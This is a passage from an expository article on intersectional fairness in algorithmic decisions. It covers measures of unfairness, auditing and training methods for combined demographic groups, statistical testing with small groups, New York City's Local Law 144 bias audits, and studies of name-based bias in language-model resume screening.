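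unfairness = α × (1 − *w*) + (1 − α) × (1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *w*)).

The first term is the failure rate of the worst-off group, and the second compares the failure rates of the two groups. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. (The printed formula omits the "1 −" in front of the last fraction, which would give two equal groups the worst possible relative score. The version here matches the paper's worked example.)

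The table applies this to the bank with α at 0.5, using approval as the measure of success.

| Bank's policy | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 42% | 0.63 |
| Cut every group to 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Raise every group to 42% | 42% | 42% | 0.29 |

Unlike differential fairness, the measure now gives levelling up a better score than levelling down. However, for any α below 1, it still scores levelling down as an improvement on the current model. In the example with two models, the one that is better for both groups scores better only if α is above 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an α of 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most, but at that value the model that is worse for both groups still scores better.

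They also say that when α is 0, their measure ranks models in the same order as differential fairness. This isn't always true, because the relative term compares failure rates. Success rates of 90% and 99% have a ratio close to 1, but the corresponding failure rates of 10% and 1% differ by a factor of ten.

Their more important contribution is the evidence that levelling down happens in practice. They tested several popular methods for training fair models on a range of datasets, and found no consistent improvement over a simple model with no fairness constraint. Many methods reduced the gap by harming the best-off group alone, or both the best-off and the worst-off groups. This harm is easy to miss when there are many combined groups, because most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should therefore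 also report each group's rate with and without the fairness constraint.

### When single-attribute gaps predict combined ones

With many attributes, an institution may have enough data to measure the gap for each attribute but not for each combination. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, study what can be inferred about the gaps for combinations from the gaps for single attributes. The answer depends on whether the attributes are independent, meaning that knowing a person's value for one doesn't help predict their value for another.

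Suppose each of four combined groups has 100 applicants, with these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Majority | 18% | 30% | 24% |
| All | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The rate for men is 1.67 times the rate for women, and the rate for majority applicants is 1.5 times the rate for minority applicants. The highest rate among the combined groups is 2.5 times the lowest, which is 1.67 × 1.5. On the logarithmic scale of differential fairness, the two gaps of 0.51 and 0.41 add up to 0.92.

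This works because gender and race are independent among both the applicants and the people selected. Women are half the applicants of each race and 37.5% of the people selected from each race. When both conditions hold, the single-attribute rates determine each combined rate. The rate for minority women is the overall 20%, multiplied by 15/20 for gender and 16/20 for race, which is 12%.

The allocation of the 20 flats met the first condition but not the second. All the women selected were majority women, so minority women received no flats even though both gaps were zero.

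Molina and Loiseau's measure covers rejections as well as selections, so they also require the attributes to be independent among the people rejected. Under all these conditions, the combined log-ratio is at most the sum of the single-attribute ones. They acknowledge that the conditions are too strong to expect in practice. For yes-or-no decisions, the conditions can hold exactly only if at most one attribute has a gap. If the people selected are more often men and more often from the majority than the people rejected, then being a man and belonging to the majority are linked among all applicants, even when the attributes are independent within each of the two groups. In the table, the attributes are not quite independent among the rejected applicants, since 52.4% of the rejected minority applicants are women, against 53.9% of the rejected majority applicants.

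For attributes that are not independent, Molina and Loiseau add a correction. For each person, they take the logarithm of the actual size of that person's combined group divided by the size it would have under independence. The standard deviation of this number over all applicants is σ. The same calculation within each outcome gives σ*ᵧ*. They combine the two into

*s*\* = (σ^(2/3) + σ*ᵧ*^(2/3))^(3/2),

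which is zero under full independence. The bound is then

combined log-ratio ≤ sum of the single-attribute log-ratios + 2√2 × *s*\*/√δ.

The result holds for all but a fraction δ of comparisons. Each comparison is between the groups of two random people who received the same decision, and measures how often each group receives that decision. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, whatever its distribution.

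With δ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the correction is about 8.9 times *s*\*. Even an *s*\* of 0.5 would add 4.5 to the log-ratio, so the bound would allow one group's rate to be almost 90 times another's if every single-attribute gap were zero. Molina and Loiseau describe their bounds as "not very effective" and regard them mainly as a way to understand the role of independence.

The bound may also fail to protect tiny groups, because few random comparisons involve them and a guarantee for 90% of comparisons may leave them out. Molina and Loiseau criticise the size-weighted gap for allowing severe unfairness to such groups, but they defend their bound by suggesting that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in 1,000 is fair to an extent, and that the institution might compensate that person directly.

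The sum of the single-attribute log-ratios worked better as an estimate of the combined gap than as part of a bound. Molina and Loiseau trained a model to predict poverty from the 1990 US census, which has 2,458,285 records. They chose 12 sets of eight attributes, such as sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home, for which the full data included every combination with both outcomes. This let them compare the true combined gap with estimates from samples of 100 to 2,000 people. The sum was reasonably close to the true gap on average. The standard alternative estimates every combination directly and fills in missing data with an assumed starting value, and with 2,000 people its results depended almost entirely on that value.

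Merging attributes improves the estimate. If gender and race are strongly linked, the institution can treat each combination of the two as one value of a single attribute. It then needs independence only between this merged attribute and the rest. An algorithm starts with separate attributes and repeatedly merges those that give the lowest *s*\*, as long as every value of the merged attribute appears in the data with both outcomes.

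The method still fails when differences between combined groups cancel out within each attribute. In artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated rates, each attribute had almost no gap, so the sum of the gaps was close to zero even though the combined groups differed. An institution that suspects this has to compare the combined groups directly.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

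Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. An auditor knows each person's sensitive attributes and the decision they received. If some group has an unusual selection rate, membership in that group helps predict the decisions.

Suppose a model selects half of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An auditor who guesses "rejected" for everyone in the group and "selected" for everyone else is right 58% of the time, which is 8 points better than a coin toss, or twice the weighted gap. The improvement is always exactly twice the weighted gap when the overall selection rate is one half, so finding the group with the largest weighted gap is the same task as finding the rule that best predicts the decisions.

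Computer scientists call this task agnostic learning, which means finding a nearly optimal rule even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always do this, even for simple rules such as "female and Black and under 30". The difficulty comes from having many attributes. An auditor can check each of the 359 groups at the university with four attributes, but dozens of attributes produce too many groups to list.

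The same equivalence also helps auditors, because machine learning has many methods that usually find good rules even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Auditors can use any of these methods to search for unfair groups, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The auditor can't protect every possible group, because the people a model misjudged are themselves a group, and any imperfect model is unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define. Their experiments use linear rules, which give each sensitive attribute a weight and include everyone whose weighted total is high enough.

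To train a fair model, they set up a game between a learner, which chooses models, and an auditor, which chooses groups:

1. The learner trains a model to make as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor looks at all the models so far, as if each decision came from one of them at random, and finds the group with the largest weighted gap.
3. If the gap is above γ, the auditor adds a penalty for it. If the group's false positive rate is too high, for example, a false positive for one of its members now costs the learner more than one for anybody else.
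4. The learner trains a new model to minimise errors plus the average penalty so far, and the process returns to step 2.

The result is a random mixture of all the models. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game gets close to the lowest possible error within a polynomial number of rounds, with no group's gap much above γ. The proof assumes that both players can always solve their own problems, which the hardness result rules out in general. The experiments use linear regression for both players and a simpler version of the game that has a guarantee only in the long run.

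The first test used data on 1,994 US communities. The model used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the auditor looked for gaps in false positive rates using 18 features, most of them about race. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained models ranged from an error of about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no gap that the auditor could find. With a weighted gap of 0.025, a group of low-crime communities that made up a tenth of the data could have a false positive rate 25 percentage points away from the average. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

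In a follow-up, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, asked whether the extra constraints were necessary. Perhaps a model with equal false positive rates for each attribute would treat combined groups fairly anyway. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 |
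| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 |

Models trained to satisfy only the single-attribute constraints often had substantial gaps for combined groups. Adding the combined constraints reduced these gaps considerably and lowered accuracy slightly. However, the datasets are small, and Kearns and colleagues measured all results on the training data. One of the four datasets describes communities instead of people, so its groups are sets of towns with similar populations.

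### Exact search

Newer work shows that the regression auditor sometimes misses the worst-treated group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* replaces the auditor with an integer program, the method that earlier found valid committees. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each attribute value, such as "female" or "over 60", and searches for the combination with the largest weighted gap. Unlike a regression, it can prove that no other combination has a larger one.

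The experiments used the 2018 US census survey for California, with 4 to 12 sensitive attributes and between 1,229 and about 56 million possible groups. On samples of 50,000 people, the program proved which combination had the largest gap. It found the same groups in ten minutes as in the main experiment, which allowed almost three hours. When it searched among linear rules, as GerryFair (the published code for the learner and auditor) does, it consistently found larger gaps than GerryFair, though it didn't prove that its answers were optimal. A model that passes GerryFair's audit may therefore be over the limit.

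The groups it finds are also easier to understand. In data on commuting times, the combination with the largest gap was white women. The corresponding linear rule had 18 weights, and it was hard to tell from them who belonged to the group.

The same search can help train a model. A solver first finds the most accurate model without any fairness constraint. The search then looks for a group whose gap is above the limit, adds a constraint for that group alone, and the solver runs again. These steps repeat until no group is over the limit. The solver never needed constraints for more than 47 groups, even when there were millions of possible groups, because a model that keeps the worst-off groups within the limit usually does the same for the rest.

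The experiments trained linear models on 10,000 people and tested them on another 10,000, with a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap in false positive rates (0.005 for one dataset). On the training data, the models met the limit almost exactly. On new people, the gap sometimes exceeded the limit but was mostly less than 1.5 times as large. Accuracy fell modestly compared with an unconstrained model, and in some cases hardly at all. On the data about public health insurance, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on the training data. Part of the difference in accuracy arises because GerryFair is also designed to protect groups defined by linear rules, of which there are many more.

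The exact search replaces the regression auditor for auditing combinations of a few discrete attributes. It has not replaced the learner and auditor for training in general, because integer programs can handle only small models. In preliminary tests, the solver had difficulty with a model of three rules. The search could instead work alongside a different training method, including the gradient-based methods that train neural networks.

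Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) use a gradient-based method in *APFEx*. Selection rates change in jumps as people cross a cutoff, so they replace them with smooth approximations that a gradient can follow. Their program then switches between different ways of trading accuracy against fairness. They report smaller violations with competitive accuracy on four datasets. Kearns and colleagues and Morina and colleagues had optimised fairness over all combinations of attributes years earlier by other means, although Mondal and colleagues describe their work as the first to do so.

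All these methods need a measure of unfairness. The exact search uses the weighted gap, so it can prove that a model is within the limit even if the model rejects everyone in a very small group.

### Correcting scores after training

An institution that buys its model may be unable to retrain it, but it can still change how it uses the scores. Morina and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each combined group and, where necessary, reverse some decisions at random. They choose the cutoffs and the probabilities of reversal to keep predictions as accurate as possible within a limit on differential fairness. The institution has to know only the scores and the sensitive attributes, but it needs enough data on every combined group to set a cutoff.

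Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2024), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, correct the scores for one attribute at a time. To correct for gender, the program first finds each applicant's rank within their own gender. It then replaces the applicant's score with the average of the women's score and the men's score at that rank, weighted by group size. A woman who scores higher than 80% of women gets the same corrected score as a man who scores higher than 80% of men. Women and men then have the same distribution of scores, so any cutoff selects the same fraction of each. The program repeats the process for race, starting from the corrected scores.

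Hu and colleagues tested this on census data for 600,041 people in ten southern US states, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared it with Fairlearn, a widely used package. The F1 score measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unfairness score is the sum of the gaps between score distributions for gender and for race.

| Method | F1 score | Unfairness | Time |
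|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.753 | 0.354 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.730 | 0.009 | 11 seconds |
| Fairlearn | 0.730 | 0.207 | 355 seconds |

For the same loss of accuracy, their method removed almost all of the measured unfairness, while Fairlearn removed less than half. On a dataset with ten sensitive attributes, their method still left an unfairness score of 1.05, compared with 1.59 for Fairlearn.

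These results concern single attributes only, because the unfairness score doesn't include a term for combined groups. Hu and colleagues state that correcting one attribute after another gives the same scores in any order, and the same scores as correcting all the combinations at once. The formula they give for each step does not guarantee the second claim. Suppose the four combined groups are of equal size, and minority men and majority women have high scores while the other two groups have low ones. Women and men then have identical score distributions, as do the minority and the majority, so neither correction changes anything. The unfairness score is zero even though minority women keep their low scores.

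Correcting race separately within each gender would solve this, as would Hu and colleagues' other formula, which ranks each applicant within their combined group. Both methods need enough people in every combined group to estimate its distribution of scores, and correcting one attribute at a time was meant to avoid that requirement.

The order of the corrections can also matter to applicants if an institution introduces them in stages. In the income data, correcting for race first lowers the average prediction for women outside the minority group, and they have to wait for the gender correction to make up the loss. An institution can avoid this by making part of the gender correction at the same time. Here, a gender correction one-sixth the size of the race correction was enough to keep the average prediction for women unchanged.

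## Checking fairness when groups are small

Anyone can check a floor or a cap by counting the people selected. Equal treatment is harder to check because the institution sees only a sample of possible applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the university's 120 full combinations of attributes have about eight members each on average. If every applicant has a 20% chance of selection, a group of eight would get 1.6 places on average, but it may get none, one, two or more.

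The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a group of *n* people with a true selection rate *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.2 × 0.8/8) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. Getting it down to 1 point would take 1,600 applicants in the group. With eight applicants, the chance that nobody gets in is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so around 20 of the 120 combinations would have no one selected even though everyone had the same chance. The worst-case ratio would be 0 and differential fairness would be infinite, for a procedure with nothing wrong with it.

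### Why the largest gap grows

The gap between the highest and lowest rates also tends to widen as an auditor looks at more groups, because each additional group may have an unusually high or low rate. The table gives the typical gap, in percentage points, when everyone has the same 20% chance.

| Number of groups | 100 applicants in each group | 1,000 applicants split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
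| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 120 | 21 | 60 |

In the middle column the groups stay the same size, so the whole increase comes from making more comparisons. In the last column the groups also shrink. A gap of 60 points between the best- and worst-treated combinations is therefore not unusual.

### A test that adapts to group size

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the answer is less than some level, usually 5%, the auditor treats the gap as real. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use two versions of the test, depending on how much data there is:

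1. Count the people selected and rejected, inside the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use the standard large-sample formula to put a 95% interval around the gap between the group and everyone else.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian method. Start by treating every possible selection rate as equally likely, update this with the data, draw many plausible pairs of rates, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.
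4. Flag the group if the interval excludes zero.

The second version is necessary because the large-sample formula fails for tiny groups. One group in the Adult income data had two members, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The formula put the group's gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, a range far too narrow for two people, because a rate of exactly zero makes the estimated variation zero. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. For a group of 1,522 people, the two intervals were nearly identical.

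The test also has a minimum group size, below which no result could count as evidence of a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to provide such evidence. If the model rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The university rejects 80%, so the minimum is 16. The average combination has eight applicants, so the university could reject all of them and still pass.

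Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points, using 20 random splits of the Adult data and of COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for US criminal defendants. In some small groups every gap exceeded 10 points, but the intervals were too wide to rule out chance. One COMPAS group violated the fixed limit in about half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. In a large Adult group, by contrast, a gap of less than 10 points was statistically significant. No single limit on the size-weighted gap reproduced the test's results either. These findings are good evidence that the test is more stable than a fixed limit. They can't show that the test is right more often, since nobody knows which groups in these datasets have a true gap.

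Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a model treats 120 large groups equally, a 5% test will flag about six of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes unfair treatment of small groups even harder to detect. At the university, a group would need nearly 40 people, rather than 16, before it could ever fail the test. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead of trying to prevent every false alarm.

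### Penalties that ignore chance gaps

Noise also causes trouble in training, because a method that penalises every observed gap will lose accuracy by closing gaps that arose by chance and will not recur among new applicants. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on Ferrara and colleagues' intervals to avoid this. It counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 4 to 26 counts as 4, while a gap of 30 points with an interval from −2 to 62 counts as zero because that interval includes zero.

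The training method, called SAFER, works with an approximation of this quantity:

1. Replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve around the cutoff, so that training can make small adjustments.
2. For each group, calculate how strongly the data support a gap, and convert this into a threshold of about two standard errors.
3. Penalise the part of the gap above the threshold. The threshold stays fixed within each training step, so the model can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the gap, not by making the estimate less certain.
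4. Add a very small penalty that applies to every gap, because otherwise training stalls as gaps approach the threshold.

The experiments measured gaps in true positive rates on five datasets. Among models that at least halved the average significant gap, SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened. SAFER's lead over the runner-up, an ordinary penalty on every gap, was clearest on Adult (0.383 against 0.411), where 228 groups averaged 20 people each in the training data. The lead was negligible on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants (0.535 against 0.536).

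German Credit had almost no significant gaps to begin with, and SAFER left the model's log loss at about 0.53 even when the weight on fairness was high. Removing the threshold raised the loss to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance. On COMPAS, removing the threshold made no difference, so SAFER's advantage there came from other parts of the method, such as the smoothing. The comparison also favours SAFER because it uses the fairness measure that SAFER was built to improve.

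SAFER's main drawback concerns small groups. When a group is too small for a real gap to be statistically significant, SAFER does almost nothing to reduce that gap, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

A third remedy is to use data from related groups. The university has hundreds of applicants who are women, hundreds who are northerners and so on, so it can estimate an effect for each of these values. A model that only combines these separate effects needs 11 numbers instead of 120. Its prediction for a given combination is then a starting point, which the group's own results can override if there are enough of them.

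Suppose the model predicts a rate of 16% for a combination with eight applicants, none of whom got in. The university might give the prediction as much weight as 24 applicants, a figure it can estimate from how far the larger combinations stray from their predictions. The pooled estimate is then

(0 + 24 × 0.16)/(8 + 24) = 12%.

If 80 people had applied and none had got in, the estimate would be 3.7%.

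*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), by James Foulds and colleagues, applied Bayesian models to census and COMPAS data and found them useful for estimating fairness when data are sparse. Ferrara and colleagues object that the method still needs an arbitrary cutoff to decide which groups a system treats unfairly.

A more serious difficulty is that pooling hides discrimination specific to a combination of attributes, because it pulls each combination's estimated rate towards what the separate attributes predict. For a tiny group, the estimate comes mostly from data on other people. With the 20 flats, both genders and both races had a rate of 20%, so the model would predict 20% for minority women too. With the same weight of 24, their estimated rate would be nearly 10%, although none of the 25 got a flat.

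### Who should bear the uncertainty

An institution could accept larger gaps for smaller groups, which the size-weighted gap allows by design. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) object to this lower standard in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. People do not choose the size of their combined group, and those in a small one have the same claim to fair treatment as anyone else.

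Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an alternative based on simple hypothesis tests of how accurate a model is for each group. Unlike the weighted gap, this approach can apply the same standard, such as equal accuracy, to every group, so that a group's size affects only how much evidence there is. An auditor can then report that a group is too small to judge instead of reporting that it passed. But as Ferrara and colleagues point out, the proposal relies on large-sample formulas, which are least reliable for small groups.

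A test also has to start from a presumption, and for small groups the presumption usually decides the result. If the auditor presumes that the university is fair, a combination with eight applicants passes even if all eight are rejected. The auditor could instead presume that the group's true rate is 10% or less, half the overall rate, until the data show otherwise. A group of eight would then need at least three successful applicants to pass at the 5% level, which would happen only a fifth of the time under fair treatment. The first presumption lowers the risk of falsely accusing the institution but raises the risk of missing unfairness to the group. Statistical methods can't determine which error is worse, but the case for the second presumption is stronger where the institution could collect more data and has chosen not to.

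### Local Law 144

New York City has required checks on combined groups since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500 for a first violation. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and notes that it covers only race and gender.

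The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

For tools that produce scores, the share of people scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combinations. The law sets no minimum ratio, but many readers compare the results with 0.8, US regulators' rule of thumb for adverse impact.

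Chance alone can push the lowest ratio below that figure, because the formula divides the lowest rate by the highest. Suppose a tool selects each applicant with 20% probability and the 14 combinations are equal in size. The lowest ratio will typically be about 0.43 with 1,000 applicants, 0.77 with 10,000 and 0.92 with 100,000. Real categories are very unequal in size, so the selection rates of the smallest ones vary even more by chance.

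The city's rules let the auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must justify this and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The cutoff fits the statistical problem poorly because it is a percentage rather than a count. At an employer with 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, whose selection rate has a standard error of less than 1 point. At an employer with 200 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of four.

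Another rule deals with small samples more directly by letting an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling makes the groups larger, but the result describes the average user. An employer that sets a much higher cutoff than the others could have very different ratios.

Few employers have published audit reports. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public report. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under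 the law, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Most of those in the study of 267 employers met the 0.8 rule of thumb, but other research suggests that many hiring tools do not. The researchers suspect that employers withhold bad results because publishing them could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fine.

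In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city agency responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, more staff and a more aggressive approach, but it describes the agency's work in general, not its record on hiring tools.

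### Invented applicants

An auditor who invents applicants can create as many as necessary in each group. The usual method is to send employers the same CV under different names and compare the responses. Because the CVs are otherwise identical, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in responses. The journalists who altered Rotterdam's welfare records used the same idea.

With human employers, the number of applications is still limited. The economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent out nearly 1,500 applications in Germany for a fictitious woman, changing only her name and photograph. The callback rate was 18.8% with a German name, 13.5% with a Turkish name, and 4.2% with a Turkish name and a headscarf. This last combination was a severe disadvantage, but no application combined a German name with a headscarf, so the experiment can't show whether the headscarf would have disadvantaged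 a German-named applicant just as much.

Small groups don't limit audits of language models, because an auditor can have a model rate hundreds of thousands of CVs. At a 20% selection rate, 1,600 CVs per group give a standard error of 1 percentage point, so testing 120 combinations of attributes takes 192,000 ratings. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. At a given cutoff, these differences would change the probability of being hired by around 1 to 3 percentage points, which is too little to detect in most employers' own data.

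*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured men's names in 52% of tests and women's in 11%. But among Black names, they favoured women's in 67% of tests and men's in 15%, and they never favoured Black men's names over white men's. An audit of gender alone would have shown that the models disadvantaged women but missed that Black men did worst.

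The two studies disagree about gender overall but agree that Black men fare badly. A floor for men or a floor for Black applicants might not correct this. Newer models have since replaced the ones both studies tested. These audits also measure only the effect of the name. If a model undervalues the schools that women from one region tend to have attended, an audit using identical CVs will not detect the problem. Names can suggest age and class as well as race and gender, so the auditor has to choose them carefully.

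### Separate effects or a specific combination

Even a precisely measured gap does not show whether minority women face separate penalties for race and gender or one specific to the combination, the distinction that Crenshaw drew. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether common measures can tell these apart. They define the interaction between gender and race as

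rate for minority women − rate for minority men − rate for majority women + rate for majority men.

This is zero if the two penalties add together. For the 20 flats, it is 0 − 40 − 40 + 0 = −80 points.

Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial sets of 10,000 loan decisions. One had no bias, one had a gender effect, one had separate gender and race effects, one had an effect only for the combination of gender and race, and one had all three effects. They applied four measures, including the size-weighted gap and two based on ratios between rates. Scores were higher for the separate effects than for the combination-specific effect, and highest with all three effects. In further runs, every measure rose steadily as either separate or combination-specific discrimination became stronger, so a given score could come from either kind.

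The second finding is more solid, and a small example shows why it must hold. Suppose two institutions each have four combined groups of equal size.

| | Minority women | Minority men | Majority women | Majority men | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First institution | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0 points |
| Second institution | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | −20 points |

Both institutions have the same four rates in a different order. The worst-case ratio, differential fairness and the largest weighted gap among the four groups depend only on the rates and the group sizes, so they are the same for both.

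The first finding, that the measures respond more to separate effects, is weaker. It depends on how large a gap each artificial dataset contained, and Kanubala and Valera generated each dataset only once. They also rescaled the scores so that the lowest dataset got 0 and the highest got 1, so the near-zero scores for the unbiased data show little more than that it scored lowest. The dataset meant to contain only a combination-specific effect doesn't quite fit their own definition, which the 20 flats fit better. The definition requires no overall gap by gender or by race, but an effect on Black women alone also changes the average for all women and for all Black people.

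Measuring the interaction directly is possible, but it needs more data. With 100 people in each of four groups and rates around 20%, the standard error is 4 points for the gap between women and men and 8 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the gender gap would take four times as many people.

Whether there is an effect specific to minority women can also depend on the scale. In the earlier example with rates of 12%, 20%, 18% and 30%, the separate penalties multiply exactly, so there is no such effect on a ratio scale. In percentage points, the interaction is +4, meaning that the rate for minority women is 4 points higher than adding the two penalties would predict. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate the effects of each attribute from the effect of their combination, though these methods require assumptions about how the attributes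 influence factors such as education and income.

The common measures are still useful to an auditor who wants to know which group needs help. Mothers in Rotterdam, for example, needed help even though their two penalties only added up. Whether penalties only add up matters more for choosing a remedy, because removing the separate penalties for race and gender would fix the problem at the first institution in the table but not at the second.

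## What combined-group constraints gain and what they cost

A floor for minority women changes who gets a place. If the institution's scores underrate minority women, the change can bring in better people. If the scores are accurate, meeting the floor means passing over higher scorers.

### Selecting people with biased scores

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study an evaluator who unconsciously underrates some groups. Their model works like this:

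1. Every applicant has a true value, meaning what they would contribute if selected. True values follow the same probability distribution in every group.
2. Each group that faces bias has a bias factor between 0 and 1, and the evaluator sees only that fraction of a member's true value. For someone in several such groups, the factors multiply. With factors of 0.9 for women and 0.8 for minority applicants, the evaluator sees 72% of a minority woman's true value.
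3. The evaluator picks the people with the highest total observed value that the floors allow.
4. The measure of success is the total true value of the people selected, divided by the highest total that any selection of that size could have.

Some evidence suggests that biases compound. In a study of Swedish fellowship applications that Mehrotra and colleagues cite, women with no connection to the committee scored significantly lower than women who had one, and lower than men with no connection.

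Suppose 240 people apply for 120 places, 60 from each combination of gender and race, and true values in each combination are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best 30 people in each combination average 0.75, so the highest possible total is 90. Suppose also that both bias factors are close to 0, so the evaluator sees almost no value in women or minority applicants, and even less in minority women.

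| Floors | Minority women | Minority men | Majority women | Majority men | Total true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| 40 women, 40 minority | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 60 women, 60 minority | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 women, 80 minority | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 30 from each combination | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Without floors, the evaluator takes every majority man, however weak. Proportional floors of 60 women and 60 minority applicants make the result worse. Each minority woman counts towards both floors, so the evaluator takes all 60 minority women and fills the other places with majority men. The total of 60 is what a lottery would achieve on average.

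Floors of 40 or 80 raise the total to 80, which is 8/9 of the best total. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that with this mix of applicants, no single-attribute floors can do better than 8/9 as the pool grows and the bias factors approach 0.

The reason is the number *x* that the totals left free in the example of the 20 flats. Replacing a minority man and a majority woman with a minority woman and a majority man changes neither the number of women nor the number of minority applicants. If all four people have the same true value *v*, nothing is gained. But with bias factors β₁ and β₂, the evaluator sees a gain of

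*v* × (1 − β₁ − β₂ + β₁β₂) = *v* × (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂).

This is positive whenever both groups face bias, so the evaluator keeps making such swaps after they start to lower the true total.

Setting a floor for every combination of attributes rules out the swap. Everyone within a combination has the same bias factor, so the evaluator ranks them correctly and errs only in how many to select. Since true values follow the same distribution in every combination, the right number to select from each is, on average, proportional to its size. The institution can therefore set the floors without knowing how large the bias is.

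Mehrotra and colleagues shift the floors slightly from proportional shares towards an equal split, because chance matters more in small combinations:

floor = (1 − ε) × proportional share + ε × places / number of combinations.

With 120 places, four combinations and ε at 0.1, a combination due 6 places gets a floor of 8.4, and one due 60 gets 57. With these floors, selection from a large enough pool achieves on average at least 1 − ε of the best total. The floors add up to 120, so the evaluator cannot choose how many people to take from each combination. In effect, the combinations are separate pools, like those in Brazil's 2012 law.

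### Milder bias and unequal values

The 8/9 result requires very strong bias. The proof gives a useful limit only if both factors are below 2/27, so the evaluator sees less than 7.4% of the true value of a majority woman or a minority man. A second theorem covers milder bias, but in this example it guarantees a shortfall of only ((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/24)², which is under 0.2% even with factors near 0.

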